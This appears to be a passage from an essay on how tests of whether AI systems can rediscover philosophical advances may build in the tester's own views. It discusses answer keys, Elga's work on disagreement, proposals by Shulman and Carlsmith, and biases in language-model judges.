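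A prompt that mentions bookmakers with limited computing power gives away the criterion's central idea and leaves the system a hard but mostly mathematical task. Listing the features that people wanted and asking for a single condition that implies them would reveal less, though the system would still learn that such a condition exists. Describing only the problem would reveal the least, but the system might then answer with Hacking's proposal, something like MacFie's model, or a criterion nobody has thought of.

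A grader could assess a new criterion by checking whether any algorithm can meet it and how many of the desired features follow from it. But the list of features comes from Garrabrant and colleagues, so it may favour their solution. The grader should not require the system to claim that its criterion is the correct standard of reasoning. A system that proved the theorems should get full marks even if it then pointed out that they permit any beliefs at all for the first trillion days.

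## Whether choosing targets builds in the tester's own views

The researchers who devised logical induction also compiled the list of features that counts in its favour. Anyone who chooses targets for a rediscovery test is in a similar position, because the targets may suit views the tester already holds. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A rediscovery test needs an answer key.
2. In philosophy, an answer key contains a philosophical claim.
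3. Testers favour keys they believe.
4. A system that shares the tester's views is more likely to match those keys.
5. Therefore a high score partly measures agreement with the tester.

The risk of building in the tester's own views is a strong argument against verdict keys. Suppose a tester who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem uses "take both boxes" as the key. Two systems could reason equally well, yet one could score 100% and the other 0% because they favor different answers. If the key also required a good argument, a lucky guess would no longer pass, but the system that takes one box would still fail.

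The argument is much weaker against a conditional key. For the same problem, such a key might contain only the claim that an act can have the higher expected value on one calculation and the lower on another. The tester believes this, as does everyone who has checked the arithmetic, so the third premise no longer distinguishes between testers. The fourth premise mostly fails as well, since a one-boxer can do both calculations as easily as a two-boxer.

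Even a conditional key lets in some of the tester's views, because choosing a target implies that the advance was worth reaching, which no proof establishes. A critic of total utilitarianism might choose the repugnant conclusion, while a defender might choose the theorem that total utilitarianism's rivals must give up some attractive principle. Both keys would be correct, but a test of ten correct results that are all awkward for utilitarians would favour systems that tend to look for faults in utilitarianism.

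### Where testers look for targets

Gettier cases, Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty, the repugnant conclusion and logical induction all come from work published in English since 1950. A tester trained in analytic philosophy would think of them first. The available tools make it easy to consider no others, because the PhilPapers survey mostly reached people who publish in English and talkie was trained only on English text.

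Other traditions have candidates too. In the 11th century the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a person who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air with nothing to see, hear or touch. He thought this person would be aware of existing but not of having a body. A tester could write a key much like the one for Nozick's experience machine, requiring a case of this kind and an explanation of which theory of self-awareness it threatens. But the model would have to be trained only on texts from before Avicenna's time, mostly in Arabic and Greek, and too few may survive.

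Translating the problem into English would only partly help. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) warns that a translated benchmark may test a different mix of abilities than an exam written in the original language. A translator of philosophy also has to choose English terms, many of which already belong to one side of an English-language debate.

A list of papers that the tester happens to know is a convenience sample, meaning one made up of the examples that are easiest to get. Such samples are common in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review also points out that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if a benchmark doesn't measure what it claims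 to.

### Prompts and near misses

The wording of a prompt can favour one side even when every word is true. A two-boxer might describe Newcomb's problem by stressing that the money is already in the box or it isn't, while a one-boxer might mention that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars. Parfit's phrase "repugnant conclusion" suggests how to react before any argument is given. These cues shouldn't affect whether a system can do a calculation, but they may affect which calculation it tries. A tester could ask someone on the other side to rewrite the prompt, then run both versions.

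Grading leaves more room for favouritism, especially when an output almost meets the key. For example, a system might describe a good Newcomb-like case, get one of the two calculations slightly wrong and then defend taking one box. A one-boxer may treat the error as a careless slip, while a two-boxer may treat it as a failure to understand the problem.

Even mild favouritism can matter. In an invented example, two equally good systems each produce near misses 40% of the time. The grader passes 70% of the near misses whose conclusions the grader favours and 50% of the others. The system that shares the grader's views will then score 8 percentage points higher (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08).

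Expert graders have run into this difficulty. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings of 951 objections to short texts on philosophy, politics and AI, an earlier and smaller collection than the one they later built into a benchmark. Some objections were vague but pointed towards a good objection the rater already had in mind, and it was hard to decide how much credit they deserved. Objections written by language models sometimes made a correct point, then showed that the model hadn't understood it. A key that requires an explanation would catch some of these cases, but a sympathetic grader can fill in a missing explanation without noticing.

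### Elga on whom we count as competent

Even if a competent philosopher can recognise good work on the other side, Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a reason to doubt that this solves the problem.

Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and you consider her just as good a judge as you are. You think Horse A won and she thinks Horse B did. Elga argues that you should consider the two of you equally likely to be right. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own judgement whenever you disagreed, then after many races you could conclude that she had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge. That would be absurd, because nobody would ever have told you which horses won.

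A tester who marks a system wrong whenever it disagrees with him makes the same mistake. The system is bound to look like a worse philosopher than he is, but its score measures only how often the two disagree.

On Elga's equal weight view, when someone disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should be the one you would have given, before reasoning about the disputed question, to being right in a disagreement of that kind. Elga thinks this doesn't require people to give up their opinions on almost everything controversial. It might seem to, because they all have clever, well-informed friends who disagree with them, but they rarely regard those friends as equally reliable on the question at issue.

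His example is a disagreement about abortion between Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann may think Beth is intelligent, thoughtful and honest. But they have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it.

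It is different when two friends get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922. Each can judge the other's skill from her training and record in arithmetic, without relying on any view about the answer to this problem.

Beth disputes the related questions too, but Elga argues that if Ann set those aside as well, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability left. Beth may be good at mathematics or film criticism, but Ann's ideas about which abilities make someone good at ethics are part of Ann's own ethical outlook.

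On controversial questions, then, we tend to count as our equals people who already share our views on related matters. Elga thinks Ann's low estimate of Beth can be reasonable. But Beth can reasonably have the same opinion of Ann, and then neither has much reason to trust a test that the other designed. A physicalist and a dualist grading an essay on consciousness would both think they were grading skill, but the physicalist may treat an interest in neuroscience as a sign of competence, while the dualist may look for a willingness to take experience seriously.

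Conditional keys are closer to the multiplication problem. A dualist and a physicalist can check a proof in the same way, and each can use past proofs to judge how well the other does it. But Elga notes that we might have no independent way to assess someone who denied that 1 + 1 = 2.

### Grading the reasoning

Bentham's Bulldog suggests a way to train AI systems in philosophy that is meant to keep the graders' opinions out. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on their reasoning, "not agreement", and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems would then grade the next generation, and the process would repeat. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as someone might see how good Parfit's work is without being able to match it.

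That claim is plausible for arguments that a reader can check, but people may be worse at recognising a promising new starting point. Grading reasoning also still requires philosophical standards. A grader has to decide how much weight an intuition deserves and whether a simple theory can override it, and philosophers disagree about both. *ArgBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle arguments, attributes some errors in rating arguments to the fact that an argument's quality often depends on its audience.

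The essay also makes an exception that allows graders to treat a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, as evidence that a system reasoned badly. This is sensible for the shape of the Earth, but it would be risky in philosophy. David Lewis believed that every possible world is as real as ours. Many of his colleagues found this incredible and still thought him one of the best philosophers of his generation.

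*Reflection and Disagreement* discusses a similar exception. You and a friend divide a restaurant bill, and you get $28 each while she gets $280. You can reasonably trust your own answer, because you would have expected in advance to be right in a case where hers seemed insane to you. But if she finds your answer just as absurd, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disputes, you no longer have that reason to favor your own. Friends can build up such a record because they can check who was right about a bill, but philosophers seldom have one to consult.

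Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the ladder might fail. The ideal Kantian philosopher could be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case improving the systems' reasoning would never bring them to the same conclusion. The initial graders' favouritism might also be passed on, because their preferences would help shape the systems that grade the next generation.

### Shulman's proposal

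The same essay describes a proposal from Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, that would avoid philosophical keys. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or ways of forming beliefs. One system might give more weight to intuitions than another, prefer simpler theories, or favour general principles over judgements about particular cases. The developers would test the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the one that did best.

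Forethought's 2024 list of project ideas contains a related suggestion that experiments with AI might show which intuitions and heuristics best predict the right answer. Shulman, whom the list credits with many of its ideas, has told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that advanced technology should eventually allow very good forecasting and science in every area, within the limits of what is possible. If so, there would be many checkable questions on which to compare the systems.

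A grader on this plan would never need to decide whether utilitarianism is true. But somebody would still choose the constitutions and the checkable questions, and assume that methods that work on those questions also work in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two constitutions could also produce equally accurate election forecasts but give very different weight to moral intuitions, because no election result would test that difference. The developers would then need some other reason to choose between them.

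Adding rediscovery targets to the record would make it more relevant, because the systems would also have to show that they could do philosophy. But whoever chose the targets would bring some of their own views back in.

### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog wants to keep the graders' opinions out as far as possible. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks we may want AI systems to depend on human ways of thinking. (He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) He points out that philosophers often work out how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AI systems will have to do this all the time. For example, a system that can predict exactly how people will react to its words needs some idea of which ways of influencing them count as manipulation.

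There may be no objectively correct way to extend such a concept, but people could still care a great deal that AI extends it their way. Carlsmith therefore uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He recognises that different people might endorse different kinds, and compares "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whose wishes an AI system should serve. He assumes that the answer to both is some person or group of people, but otherwise takes no strong position.

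If he is right, a test that measures agreement isn't necessarily faulty, but the tester should say whose agreement it measures. The standard is what those people would accept on reflection, which may differ from what they think now, so a tester's current verdicts are a poor substitute. Advances that philosophers have accepted for decades may be a better guide, because people have had time to reconsider them. Even then, Carlsmith cautions that a philosophical consensus may be wrong and feels much less like "ground truth" than an empirical result.

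Conditional keys are less useful for testing whether a system understands concepts such as manipulation as people do. An alien intelligence could prove Lewis's triviality result without sharing any human idea of honesty. A tester would need cases with people's verdicts attached. It is less clear whether human verdicts should settle Gettier cases. If knowledge is just whatever people's concept of it picks out, their verdicts after careful thought may be the right standard. If knowledge has a nature of its own, as Weatherson's argument supposes, nearly everyone could be wrong about these cases.

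Carlsmith also distinguishes being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability by default and worries more about whether they will use it. A rediscovery test mainly provides evidence of ability, since a system that produces an excellent counterexample when asked might reason quite differently when nobody has set it a philosophical problem.

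These positions suit different subjects. A tester can judge a proof without asking whose version is correct. But in ethics, a tester who assumes either that there is a truth to discover or that there is only what people would endorse has already taken a side in metaethics.

### Language models as judges

A tester with thousands of outputs may want language models to grade them, but these models have philosophical leanings. The post *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* reports how five models answered questions from that survey when asked how they would answer if they had opinions. All five chose or leaned towards atheism, empiricism and the view that free will is compatible with determinism. They also all gave contextualist answers about knowledge, a question on which epistemologists are split. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 all chose physicalism and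 moral realism. Of those four, only Gemini took both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

This was an informal experiment on models that are now badly out of date, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would answer. But it suggests a problem with Bentham's Bulldog's idea of looking for conclusions on which different models converge, because models that learned from much of the same text may converge for that reason alone. A panel of five model judges could also be less diverse than two philosophers who disagree.

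There is some direct evidence about how well models grade philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues include a joke argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one objection in the collection, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because reporting that someone has a moral belief isn't making a moral claim. A better objection is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection 0.9 and described it as identifying a well-known fallacy. The objection does resemble a standard criticism of such arguments,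 which may explain the high score. In a rediscovery test, a judge like this could pass an output that merely sounds like the famous answer.

Other models did better overall. On the 209 objections that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, his scores differed from her first scores by an average of 0.139 on the collection's measure of error, where 0 is a perfect match. GPT-5, the best model tested, had an error of 0.208. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models of 2025 were approaching expert performance, and newer ones may have reached it. But a model that matches these experts perfectly would also match any biases they share.

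Model judges also have more general weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found severe bias in most judges, including strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koo and colleagues that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. One of the biases they tested for was the bandwagon effect, a preference for what most people believe whether or not it is correct. A judge with this bias would favour the majority view in philosophy even if the tester had left it out of the key.

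Letting a judge examine the evidence doesn't always correct its bias. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges each confirmed that a system had moved all 200 rows of a database. One had first received a false expert assessment of the work. It deferred to the expert, lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the system. A judge grading philosophy can't check the work by counting rows, so a mistaken answer key might mislead it even more easily.

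A tester could tell the judge to ignore a response's conclusion, as *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) does by instructing GPT-4o not to reward or penalise a response for its stance. The instruction is sensible, but it would be hard to tell from the judge's explanations whether it had worked. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that information about who wrote a response, or when, affected model judges' verdicts, and that their explanations often did not mention it. This is a particular concern for vintage models, whose style gives away their period even if the tester removes all labels.

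The choice of criteria can also build in the tester's views. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored how well models defended their answers to dilemmas, and people reviewed the cases where their scores differed. One criterion was whether the defence's claims were reasonable to believe. A dualist and a physicalist would apply that criterion very differently to an essay about the mind. If both judges favour the same view, their scores will agree and nobody will review the result.

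Experiments can reveal some of this bias. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) used prompts in which a philosophy professor states her belief in a priori knowledge and asks for the model's view, to see whether the model would echo hers. Similarly, a tester could tell a judge in some runs that the test's author takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and in others that she takes both, and see whether the grades change. The tester could also give the judge two answers that are identical except for the final verdict.

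### Remedies and their limits

Conditional keys do the most to keep a tester's views out, but they favour philosophy stated as premises and conclusions. In 1927 the German philosopher Martin Heidegger described how a carpenter at work hardly notices the hammer until it breaks. His admirers think this changed our understanding of how people relate to the world. A tester could extract a conditional claim from the description, but his admirers would probably say the claim missed the point, which was to describe something familiar that earlier philosophers had overlooked. A tester who uses only conditional keys therefore takes a side on which kinds of philosophy count, even if each key is neutral.

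A tester can also include targets that support views he rejects. A two-boxer could use the strongest argument for taking one box, and a physicalist could use Chalmers's zombie argument with every premise written out. This helps balance the list, but it doesn't work when the target is a verdict, because he would then be rewarding what he regards as a mistake. He might also choose weak arguments for the other side without realising it, so it would be better to let people who hold those views choose the targets and write the first draft of each key.

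Opponents can also help with grading, and there is evidence that they can agree. When Cooper's group discussed the objections that several of them had rated, most of their large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters who held opposite views on whether one objection's conclusion was true still came to agree closely about the objection's strength. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions makes grading much less subjective, but not completely objective.

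One of the three large disagreements that remained was over whether a person born without legs is as unfree as a person whose legs the government removed at birth. Four raters scored the objection based on this comparison 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, depending partly on how convincing they found the example. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Suitable raters are hard to find because, as Elga argues, each side may regard the other's best people as unreliable. A tester could let each side nominate its own graders and publish their scores separately.

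Accepting several answers would keep a system from being marked wrong for a defensible conclusion that the tester dislikes. But if the answer key for Newcomb's problem accepts both taking one box and taking two, it rules out neither choice, and the score depends entirely on how the arguments are graded. The key will also omit any answer that nobody has thought of yet.

Testers should set the targets, prompts and keys before running the test. Otherwise they might drop a target that their favourite system missed, or decide after reading an output that it was close enough. Setting a biased key in advance doesn't make it fairer, and the key may not cover a good answer that nobody foresaw. Testers could report such answers separately, without changing the original score.

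Measuring agreement directly would also help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and that a good set of tests should also distinguish that ability from others. A tester could poll each system on the disputed verdicts in a separate session, and check whether agreement with the tester predicts its score on the rediscovery test. With only a handful of vintage models, the result would be very uncertain. Even a clear correlation might mean either that the test favours systems that share the tester's views, or that the tester is right and better philosophers are more likely to agree with him.
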